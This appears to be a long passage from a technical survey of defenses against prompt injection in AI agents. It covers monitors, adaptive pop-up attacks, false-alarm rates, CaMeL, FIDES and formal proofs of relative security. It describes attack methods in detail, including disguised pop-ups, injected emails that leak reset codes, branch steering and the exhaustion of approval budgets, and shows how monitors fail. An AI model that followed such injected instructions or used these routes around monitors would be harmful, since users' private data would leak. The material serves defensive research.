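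The comparison favors PROVISO because its developers trained it on 5,769 calls from the same benchmark but used the other monitors as released. Another language model read the tool results and summarized each case for PROVISO, so hostile text in those results could influence the summaries. Yan and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to PROVISO.

The results on AgentDojo are less informative about the monitor because PROVISO chose between two complete runs of each task, and both runs already used a defense against injections. Seven of 2,516 attacks succeeded with PROVISO, compared with five and eight for the two defenses on their own. But PROVISO increased the number of cases in which the agent finished the task and the attack failed, from 2,066 with the better single run to 2,147. To get this benefit, a developer has to run every task twice in a copy of the environment, which is hard when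 a task involves other people's systems.

It is also unclear how much the labels help. On a test of malicious skills, removing the labels lowered PROVISO's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, from 85.8 to 85.3. A difference this small could be due to chance. That test has no user request to compare with the outside text, so the labels may matter more for payments and email.

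### Pop-ups that adapt to the defense

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against an attacker who could adapt to them. They made 360 web pages with pop-ups that looked routine, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. Each pop-up had a button that led to a download, a fake login form or a request for permissions. The page's code contained the button's real destination, but a screenshot of the page didn't show it.

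Half the pages were for browser-use agents, which see a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields. The others were for computer-use agents, which see only the screenshot. Both kinds ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The defenses fell into three classes:

- **Content detectors** look for injected instructions in the page.
- **Action monitors** check each proposed action against the user's task. DeAction was the only one in the test.
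- **Prompt defenses** give the agent warnings or examples of safe behavior.

The attacker, another copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, received a description of the defense and had up to ten rounds per page. In each round, it could change the pop-up's wording and the page's background, then see how the defense and the agent responded. The search stopped when the agent completed the harmful step. Zhang and colleagues then ran the chosen page three more times.

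The table shows how often the agent completed the harmful step before a defense intervened, on the original pages and after the search.

| Defense | Class | Browser use, original | Browser use, adapted | Computer use, original | Computer use, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.3% | Not reported | 92.0% | Not reported |
| WARD-2B | Detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
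| DeAction | Action monitor | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| WASP warning | Prompt | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| ICD, with worked examples | Prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defenses | 11 for browser use, 10 for computer use | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Most of the defenses had almost no effect even before the attacker adapted. The attacks' routine wording seems to be the main reason, since WARD-2B, SnapGuard and DeAction stopped every browser-use attack in an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the harmful task.

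SnapGuard looked much better on the original pages, but nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity. Plain borders and sparse pages triggered that check regardless of what the pop-up asked for. Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker could adjust the page.

DeAction, whose results matter most for monitoring actions, did best when the requested action was plainly unrelated to the task, such as installing a browser extension while looking for a hotel. A click to sign in or pass a security check is harder to judge because the task may well require it. With browser-use, DeAction gave only modest protection and raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs. Zhang and colleagues had replaced its usual model with Qwen3-VL-8B, and a stronger model might do better.

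Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. It then stopped all the original attacks, but it flagged 76.7% of legitimate pop-ups in the browser-use setting and 38.9% in the computer-use setting. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. A fixed check on the button's destination might work better, since the address is in the page's code, although many legitimate sites also send users to another address to sign in.

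### Most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 step in 10,000 is hostile, and that a monitor catches 95% of hostile steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million steps:

- 100 steps are hostile, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 steps are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.
- The share of alarms that are real is 95 / (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9%.

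Yan and colleagues' skill tests show the same effect in measured data, even though attacks were far more common. Of 1,650 skills, 150 were malicious. Sentry's language-model scanner caught all 150 but also flagged 124 harmless skills, so only 55% of its alarms were real. If 1% of skills were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 11% of its alarms would be real.

If the monitoring program blocks every flagged step, agents will often fail at ordinary work. With a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors, a harmless task of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Task Shield instead sends the agent an explanation and lets it try again, which makes each false alarm less disruptive.

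Asking the user about each alarm works poorly for a different reason. The user would see about 105 false alarms for every real one. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had answered 50 or more permission prompts caught about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, users would stop about 5 of the 100 hostile steps.

Logging alarms doesn't interrupt anyone, and it lets an investigator look for patterns, such as many alarms caused by the same sender. But logging doesn't stop the action, so it suits actions that someone can undo, like moving a message to a folder, and is a poor response to an email that sends out Alice's reset code.

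The best response to an alarm depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm if a hostile step goes through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)B

With p at 0.94%, blocking is worthwhile only if H is more than about 105 times B. If wrongly blocking a payment costs Alice $2 worth of time, the program should block flagged payments when a fraudulent one would cost her more than about $210. For smaller payments, it would do better to only log the alarm.

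A developer can also make the alarms more reliable by checking only the riskiest steps. Suppose only 1% of steps send data out or spend money, and all the hostile steps are among them. If the monitor checks only that 1%, 1 in 100 of the steps it checks is hostile, and about 49% of its alarms are real. Chennabasappa and colleagues are exploring checks limited to high-stakes situations, mainly to save computing time. A fixed rule can select the steps to check, but it has to cover every way data can leave, including actions that appear only to read data.

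## Keeping untrusted content away from planning, and tracking data

A monitor that reads a proposed email has to infer whether the email came from Alice's request or from a stranger's text. The designs below avoid much of this guesswork. They protect the agent's planning by keeping outside text away from the part that chooses actions. A program also records where each piece of data came from, so that fixed rules can check an action based on the origin of its data.

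### Planning before reading

In plan-then-execute, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text, and it can't add to the list afterwards. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The plan is to read the calendar and then email John Doe. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's content, because the model writes it after reading the calendar.

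When Alice asks for a summary of her new mail, the plan contains one tool call, which reads the mail. A stranger's email might still cause the model to request a call that fetches a web address, but the program wouldn't run it.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, went further and divided the work between two models and an ordinary program:

- **The privileged model** receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text.
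- **The quarantined model** reads outside text, but has no tools.
- **The controller** is the ordinary program. It runs the tools, stores their results in variables, and tells the privileged model only the variables' names.

If Alice asks for a summary of her latest email, the system works like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
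2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2. The controller replaces the name with the summary and shows the reply to Alice.

The privileged model may see an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller can verify it, for example by checking that it belongs to a fixed set of categories. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also use the summary to trick Alice into pasting private data into a stranger's website.

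### CaMeL

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to write to an address that appears in an email. In the Dual LLM design, the quarantined model extracts the address, and a stranger's email could make it return the wrong one. The privileged model wouldn't notice, because it sees only the variable's name. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) addresses this weakness with a system called CaMeL, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe and test. It works as follows:

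1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that executes the program, calls the tools and stores their results. The privileged model doesn't see those results.
3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, it calls the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
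5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the inputs and their labels against the policy for that tool.

Suppose Alice has hired a new accountant and asks her assistant to send the accountant her account number, using the address in the latest email about taxes. A stranger has just sent an email about taxes, posing as the accountant. It gives the stranger's own address and also tells the reader to fetch a web page. A simplified program for Alice's request has four lines:

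```
mail = read_mail(about="taxes", latest=1)
address = quarantined("Find the accountant's address", mail)
number = get_detail("account number")
send_mail(to=address, body=number)
```

The instruction to fetch a web page has no effect, because the program doesn't include that call and the email can't change the program. But the quarantined model returns the stranger's address. The values now have these labels:

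| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| mail | An outside sender | Alice and the sender |
| address | The quarantined model, working from mail | Alice and the sender |
| number | Alice's records | Alice |

Suppose the policy for sending mail allows Alice's private data to go only to addresses that she typed herself or saved in her contacts. The address came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the last line. Without a policy, the interpreter would have run the correct program and sent the number to the stranger.

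The interpreter would also block the call if the email really came from the accountant, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The assistant would then have to ask Alice.

### How well CaMeL works

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent passes work to specialized agents. They turned the policies off, so the results show only the effect of separating planning from outside text. Each attack success rate in the table comes from 949 attacks.

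| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL exploited messages between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the entire message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outsider. Each agent kept outside text away from its own planning, but the summary lost its untrusted label when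 it passed between agents.

The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, gives each message one channel for instructions and another for data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels as it moves.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show how much CaMeL would help it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed against that model. CaMeL's main advantage over training a model to resist injections is that better wording wouldn't help an attacker add a call to a CaMeL program, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's words.

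CaMeL makes agents less useful for ordinary work. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average across the five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. The researchers had to document the format of every tool's output to get even these results, because the privileged model has to write code to handle output it won't see.

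Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent runs in a language whose label tracking they proved sound. With its checks always on, the agent roughly matched the utility of CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels data. Its planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, decides on one call at a time rather than writing a complete program in advance.

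A label in FIDES has two parts. One is t, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The other is R, the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here t is "trusted" only if both t₁ and t₂ are. The operator ⊔ combines two labels, and R₁ ∩ R₂ contains the people in both R₁ and R₂. For example, Alice's notes for her tax return are trusted, and she and her accountant may read them. A stranger's email is untrusted, and Alice and the stranger may read it. Text that draws on both is untrusted, and only Alice may read it.

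The planner's context (everything the model has read so far) also has a label. Everything the model writes inherits that label, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context influenced the output. If the planner read one email from a stranger, its whole context and every later tool call would become untrusted.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns a result, the program compares each part's label with the context's label. If a part would make the context less trusted or more secret, the program stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still read the rest. For example, it might see an email's date but not its subject or body. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes hidden variables as the mechanism that CaMeL and FIDES share.

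The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. It can also ask a quarantined model about the contents, or reveal them, in which case the context takes on their label. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to check her last three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar:

1. The planner calls the mail tool, and the program hides the text of the emails.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request. The program forces the answer to be yes or no.
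3. The planner reveals the answer, which is yes.
4. It asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants. The program stores these in another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

A yes-or-no answer taken from a stranger's email is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit, too little to contain an instruction. FIDES records each answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

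Two basic policies use these labels. The first requires that the decision to take a consequential action, such as deleting a file, be trusted. The second requires that when an action sends data out, every recipient be among the data's permitted readers. The second policy doesn't stop an injection from triggering an email, but it limits who can receive private information.

### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. The attack counts in the table are for GPT-4o and exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored incorrectly. Utility is measured without attacks and averaged over the benchmark's four environments.

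| Agent | Successful attacks | Utility, GPT-4o | Utility, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Hidden variables only, with policies | 0 | 45.9% | 20.2% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES with policies completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same policies, or 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. But compared with an undefended agent, it completed 34 points fewer with GPT-4o and 23 points fewer with o1. Part of the loss came from the model misusing variables, which stronger models do less often. The rest came from policies that blocked the user's own tasks.

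Some of the successes were luck. In one banking task, an agent with hidden variables had to find the price of a New Year's gift without reading the descriptions of the payments. It guessed correctly because there was only one payment on January 1.

The finding that no attacks succeeded also depends on how successes are counted. By AgentDojo's own count, three attacks on FIDES with policies succeeded. Costa and colleagues excluded attacks that the policies allowed, such as one that created a calendar event with no participants, and attacks that changed only what the agent wrote. The policies therefore stopped everything the researchers had designed them to stop, but an attacker may have goals that the policies don't cover.

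The labels also favored the defense. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and treated the rest as trusted. A company protecting a real agent doesn't know in advance which data attackers will use, so it would probably have to distrust more of its data, which would reduce utility further.

### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base all their designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns, each of which limits the agent's freedom.

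| Pattern | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Action selector** chooses from a fixed list of actions | Seeing the results of its actions | Almost nothing through tool results |
| **Plan-then-execute** fixes the tool calls first | Changing the plan after reading | Alter the inputs to planned calls |
| **Map-reduce** has a separate model read each document and return a restricted answer | Passing free text on to the next step | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
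| **Dual LLM** hides outside text from the planner | Planning based on what the text says | Corrupt the values in hidden variables |
| **Code-then-execute** writes a whole program first, as CaMeL does | Taking steps that the program didn't anticipate | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| **Context minimization** removes the user's prompt before the model answers | Using the user's wording in the reply | As a malicious user, influence the database query but not the reply |

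For example, an agent might have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The agent could still send a malicious file to the accounts department, but an attacker could achieve the same thing with a fake invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for particular jobs. They consider plan-then-execute, Dual LLM and code-then-execute suitable for an email and calendar assistant like Alice's. For a software engineering agent, their summary lists only Dual LLM.

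### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that uses a computer through its screen normally looks at a new screenshot before each click, but a planner kept away from untrusted content can't see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the privileged model write a plan with branches for the situations the agent might encounter. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and answers questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

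These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never runs.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without isolation completed 109 tasks that the benchmark could grade automatically. With isolation, the agent completed 31 of those on its first attempt and 62 within five attempts. Counting all 62 as completed assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked.

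With one attempt per task, UI-TARS, a small open model, succeeded 24.4% of the time without isolation and 22.0% with it, so isolation lowered its success rate only slightly. Foerster and colleagues report an improvement from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the higher figure allows the isolated agent three attempts at each task. Much of the isolated agent's success depended on the separate, stronger model that wrote the plans.

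FIDES did about as well as CaMeL on the 60 tasks where the researchers compared them, but it used far more tokens. The researchers report a token overhead of 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES, which calls the planner again with the full history at every step.

Isolation prevents a web page from adding steps to the plan, but the page can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing any cookie notice, so the quarantined model located the fake one and the agent clicked on it, which led to the attacker's site. A check of the page's code detected the fake notice in one kind of advertisement but not in another.

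Policies are hard to write for agents that act by clicking on a screen. "Send this email to that address" has a clear meaning, but "click at this point on the screen" could mean logging in, deleting a file or opening a malicious site. The program enforcing the policy would first have to determine what the click does.

### When the next step depends on the text

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads. It did in 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. An agent that has to fix its plan in advance would probably do better on workspace tasks than on banking tasks.

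CaMeL can handle some of these tasks by including branches in its program, and FIDES can handle some with restricted answers. Requests such as "do everything on my colleague's to-do list" are harder, because the planner must read the list to choose its actions. Reading it makes the planner's context untrusted, and the policies then block any action with consequences. In the AgentDojo tests, this caused FIDES to fail many banking tasks in which the user had asked it to follow instructions in a file.

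A developer could give the quarantined model a fixed set of actions to choose from, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply. This works when the developer can foresee the jobs that might be on the list. It also lets whoever wrote the list choose among those actions, so the set shouldn't include any that would be dangerous for a stranger to choose.

Plans written in advance can also go wrong without an attacker. In several of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or equipment, so it returned data for similar ones. The program had no step to handle this and continued with the wrong data.

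### Wrong values in a correct plan

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarize three emails, one of them from a stranger, and send the summary to a colleague. The stranger's email can't change who receives the summary, but it can make the quarantined model produce an empty or misleading one. A policy could require every input to come from a trusted source, but then the assistant could never send a summary of outside mail.

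A more practical policy treats each input separately. For a message, it could require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text. Costa and colleagues describe this option, but their policy for money transfers in AgentDojo checked only whether the decision to make the transfer was trusted. A stranger then couldn't cause a payment the user hadn't requested, but an invoice the user asked the agent to pay could still supply the wrong account.

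These designs also don't protect judgment integrity. When Alice asks for the best headphones, flattering text on a shop's page can still bias the quarantined model's ranking without changing any tool calls. One AgentDojo attack tries to make the agent praise a particular place to visit, and Costa and colleagues say they don't defend against it. They note that the recommendation would carry an untrusted label, which the program could show to the user. But almost all product information comes from outsiders, so Alice would see that label on nearly every recommendation and would soon have little reason to notice it.

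### Labels, policies and approvals

Somebody has to choose the labels. FIDES can infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but other data is less clear. In the AgentDojo tests, the amount and date of a bank transaction were labeled trusted and its description untrusted. When the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, the agent judged one suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password, which the policy allowed. In reality, a stranger who sends someone money chooses the amount, so trusting it would give the stranger some influence over the agent's decision.

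Each tool that can do harm also needs a policy. Costa and colleagues assigned one of three policies to each of 27 tools in the benchmark, and a company would have to do the same for every tool it added. The policies mostly apply to one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, criticizes this limitation and uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A rule about order could stop an agent from copying a sensitive file into a shared folder and later opening the folder to everyone.

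Tracking can miss a leak even when the labels and policies are right. Garby and colleagues describe a gap in CaMeL that a short program illustrates:

```
rich = True
check = True
if balance > 10000:
    check = False
if check:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_mail(to=outsider, body="Hello")
```

The balance is secret, and the email goes out only if the balance exceeds 10,000. In that case, the program sets `check` to False, and CaMeL labels `check` as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so `rich` still counts as public, even though its value now reveals that the balance exceeds 10,000. The outsider learns this when the email arrives. A stranger who controls only the text of an email can't write this program, so the gap matters mainly if the privileged model writes something similar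 by mistake.

FIDES deliberately does not address leaks in which an observer learns a secret from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking all of them would stop the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading private data.

When a policy blocks something Alice wants, she can approve an exception. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Anthropic's later experiment with professional testers supports his prediction. Labels could make approval prompts more useful by showing Alice, for example, that the accountant's address comes from an email by an unknown sender. They could also make prompts rarer, because the program needs her approval only when the labels break a rule. But a system that can't distinguish the accountant's real address from a false one still depends on Alice to check it.

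Developers can already use this approach through FIDES, which Microsoft offers in its Agent Framework as middleware, a layer of software between the agent's other parts. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public, private or tied to a user's identity. Microsoft states that most agents in production still rely on a defensive prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions.

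## What can be proved about an agent that may be fooled

Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks showed that a defense can do well on a benchmark and still fail against a new attack. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Nobody can prove what a language model with billions of parameters will do with a particular email, so proofs about agents assume that an attacker can fool the model. The attacker may make it misbehave in any way the stated threat model allows, and the proof shows that the rest of the system still prevents certain kinds of harm. It is hard to specify exactly which harms to rule out, because a useful agent often has to give information to strangers.

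### Noninterference

The strictest definition is noninterference, which dates from the 1980s. For an agent, the secrets are the user's private data. The attacker's actions, Act, are the emails and web pages it supplies, and its observations, Obs, are the messages it receives. Noninterference requires that for any two runs r₁ and r₂ of the agent, whatever the secrets in each:

if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂), then Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)

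In other words, if Alice had a different account number, an attacker who sent the same emails would see exactly the same messages.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses a calendar assistant to show why noninterference is too strict. Alice authorizes the assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger who makes a genuine request gets a different reply depending on whether Alice is free on Tuesday. The assistant therefore violates noninterference, even though nobody has attacked it and it is doing what Alice wants.

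### Declassification

Declassification is the deliberate release of secret information. A release policy lists which releases are allowed, and the proof must show that nothing else leaks. Even a login page needs such a policy, because rejecting a wrong password tells the attacker that the password is something else. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort these policies by what information is released, who controls the release, and where in the system and when it happens.

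The policy for Alice's assistant could allow it to release her calendar. Any two runs with the same calendar would then have to look the same to the attacker, even if her reset code differed. The policy would accept the meeting replies and reject a reply that contains the code.

But somebody has to write a policy for each task, and an attacker can exploit what it leaves out. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect all sixteen in four purchases.

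### Relative security

Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same runtime monitor but never obeys outside text. An agent is relatively secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. This definition needs no separate release policy because it permits whatever the task reveals without an injection.

The idea comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor executes some instructions before determining whether they are needed, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited this to read secrets. *Relative security* (Derrick, Dongol and Edmonds, 2025) models such flaws by comparing the leaks of the optimized processor with those of an unoptimized one.

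Dongol applies the comparison to agents that plan before they read. A trusted planner fixes the tool calls, and a monitor then checks every call and every read of outside content. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if three things hold:

1. The secrets are σ₁ in the first run and σ₂ in the second.
2. The attacker does the same thing in both, so Act(r₁) = Act(r₂).
3. The attacker sees something different, so Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

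Write O for the real agent and V for the reference. O is relatively secure if, for all its completed runs r₁ and r₂ and all secrets σ₁ and σ₂:

leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ V has completed runs v₁ and v₂ with leak(v₁, v₂, σ₁, σ₂)

Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches, but the attacker's emails may differ between the two. Noninterference forbids all leaks, while relative security forbids only those that the reference can't reproduce.

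This definition compares what the attacker can learn when the agent obeys outside text with what the attacker can learn when it doesn't. Unlike the framework of Siu and colleagues, it doesn't require identifying which sentence caused an action.

### What the attacker can see and control

Each of Dongol's results holds for a particular threat model, which varies in three ways:

- **Observation.** An event-level attacker sees the contents and order of the messages it receives. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens. A third kind also sees requests that the monitor refuses, perhaps through an error message, or which of its web pages the agent reads.
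- **Control of the model.** The attacker decides which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them. An injected call can carry anything in the agent's memory. But the schedule of obedience must be fixed in advance, so it can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
- **Injection.** An obeyed instruction may produce a single tool call or run a whole program. In a design with a quarantined model, it can only corrupt that model's answer.

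The event-level definition can miss leaks because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads. Suppose an injection makes the agent fetch a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The attacker sees a request only in the first case, and so learns whether the secret is 0. The step-level definition detects this leak, but the event-level one does not.

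### Leaky Summariser and Fenced Summariser

Dongol tests the definition on small agents. The first, Leaky Summariser, looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although its plan doesn't include this. In the email, an attacker tells the agent to fetch a web address that contains the account number.

In one run with this email the number is 1111, and in another it is 2222. If the model obeys the email, the attacker's server receives a different address in each run. The reference agent never fetches anything, so no email could make it reveal the difference. The agent is therefore not relatively secure, because it has a leak that the reference agent does not.

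Fenced Summariser has the same plan, but its monitor has a fence, a rule that withdraws certain tools once the agent reads outside content. After the agent reads the email, the monitor denies any attempt by the model to fetch a page, so the attacker sees nothing in either run.

### Meeting Reply and Reset Code

In Meeting Reply, Alice's calendar assistant receives an email that isn't a meeting request but contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the model obeys. The attacker can distinguish two runs with different calendars, so the agent leaks information. But if the attacker had sent a genuine meeting request, the reference would have sent the same calendars. The agent therefore satisfies relative security even though it followed a stranger's instruction.

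In Reset Code, the assistant also holds a reset code, and the injection includes a request for it too. The attacker can distinguish two runs with different codes, but no email would make the reference send the code, so the agent does not satisfy relative security.

The favorable verdict on Meeting Reply covers only the injected request for the calendar, so it doesn't show that the assistant is safe against other injections.

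### Where to put the fence

A plan can also disable sending for the rest of the run by calling a lock. Dongol compares three positions for the lock.

| Agent | When it locks | What an injected message can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | After reading the email and then a secret | The secret |
| Middle Fence | After the email but before the secret | Private data already in memory, such as data from an earlier session |
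| Early Fence | Before the email | Nothing, because sending is already disabled |

In a processor, a barrier can go just before the code that would leak. That isn't enough for an agent, because an injection in an email can add a new leaking call, which the model may make at any point after reading the email. The barrier therefore has to take effect no later than the first read of outside content.

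### Approving a tool or an exact message

An approval lets the agent use a tool after it has read outside content. In Tool Approval, the agent repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply that Alice has approved, and sends it. Each approval permits one message, whatever its content. The agent's memory also holds private data that the plan never sends. The leaking run goes as follows:

1. The agent reads an email that tells it to send the private data.
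2. Alice approves her reply.
3. The model obeys the email before the plan sends the reply. The monitor finds an unused approval and allows the message.
4. The plan tries to send Alice's reply, but the injected message has used up the approval, so the monitor blocks it.

The attacker gets the private data and Alice's reply never goes out.

In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text, so the monitor blocks an injected message unless it is identical to her reply. If the private data matches the reply, the injected message goes out and the monitor blocks the planned reply. Either way, the attacker receives one message with the text Alice approved, and the agent is relatively secure at the event level. Dongol proves this for every injection that only sends messages, provided the model eventually stops following the injection.

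A step-level attacker can still learn whether the private data equals the reply, because the message arrives one step earlier when they match. This is almost worthless for a long document, but it could matter if the secret is a short code or a yes-or-no answer.

### The fence theorem

The result for Fenced Summariser extends to every plan, including plans that deliberately send data to outsiders. Dongol's fence theorem states that an agent is relatively secure at the event level if:

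1. The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call as soon as the agent first reads outside content.
2. Nothing later gives those tools back.
3. Each obeyed injection is a single call.
4. The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.
5. The run is finite.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference. Before the first outside read, the model has received no injection, so the two agents act identically. After that read, the monitor denies every injected call. A denial doesn't change the monitor's state or anything the attacker can see. It only delays the plan's next step, so the reference can wait during the injected call and then take the same step. The matched runs therefore have the same secrets, attacker inputs and observations, so any leak between two real runs is also a leak between the matching reference runs.

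An agent that handles one request after another has to get its tools back. In Stale Loop, Alice's daily report restores the ability to send while an old email is still in the model's context. The model then follows the old email's instructions and sends the new report to the attacker. Session Loop clears the context before restoring the tools, and it is secure. Since such loops never end, the proof also has to assume that the model can't follow injections forever.

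The theorem does not guarantee that the agent can still do its job. A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, because the reference runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities. In a reported attack on agents connected to GitHub, a code-hosting site, Alice asks the agent to look at problem reports on her public project, and a planted report contains instructions to publish private data in a proposed code change. Removing the tool that proposes changes stops the attack, but the agent may need that tool to fix the problems.

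### Verdicts on 25 agents

Dongol analyzes 25 small agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on the threat model. Most of the favorable verdicts cover only the attack in the example, so the count doesn't measure how often defenses work.

A budget of one message fails if the injection uses it first. In Budget Race, the model sends the reset code, and the monitor then blocks the planned reply. In Budget First, the plan sends its own message before reading any outside content, so the budget is used up before an injection can reach the model.

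Labels can also miss information that the plan reveals through its choices. In Tagged Branch, the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on a quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so each message passes the label check, but a corrupted answer can make the choice depend on Alice's private notes. Dongol didn't model CaMeL's strict mode, which is meant to prevent this.

The six conditional verdicts show how much the threat model matters.

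| Agent | Secure if | Leaks if |
|---|---|---|
| Call Approval | The attacker sees only messages and their order | The attacker can time each step |
| Tagged Dual LLM, which refuses to send private data | Refusals are hidden | The attacker sees the contents of refused requests |
| Permission Probe, in which a private setting controls an internal tool | Refusals are hidden | The attacker sees which tool the monitor refused |
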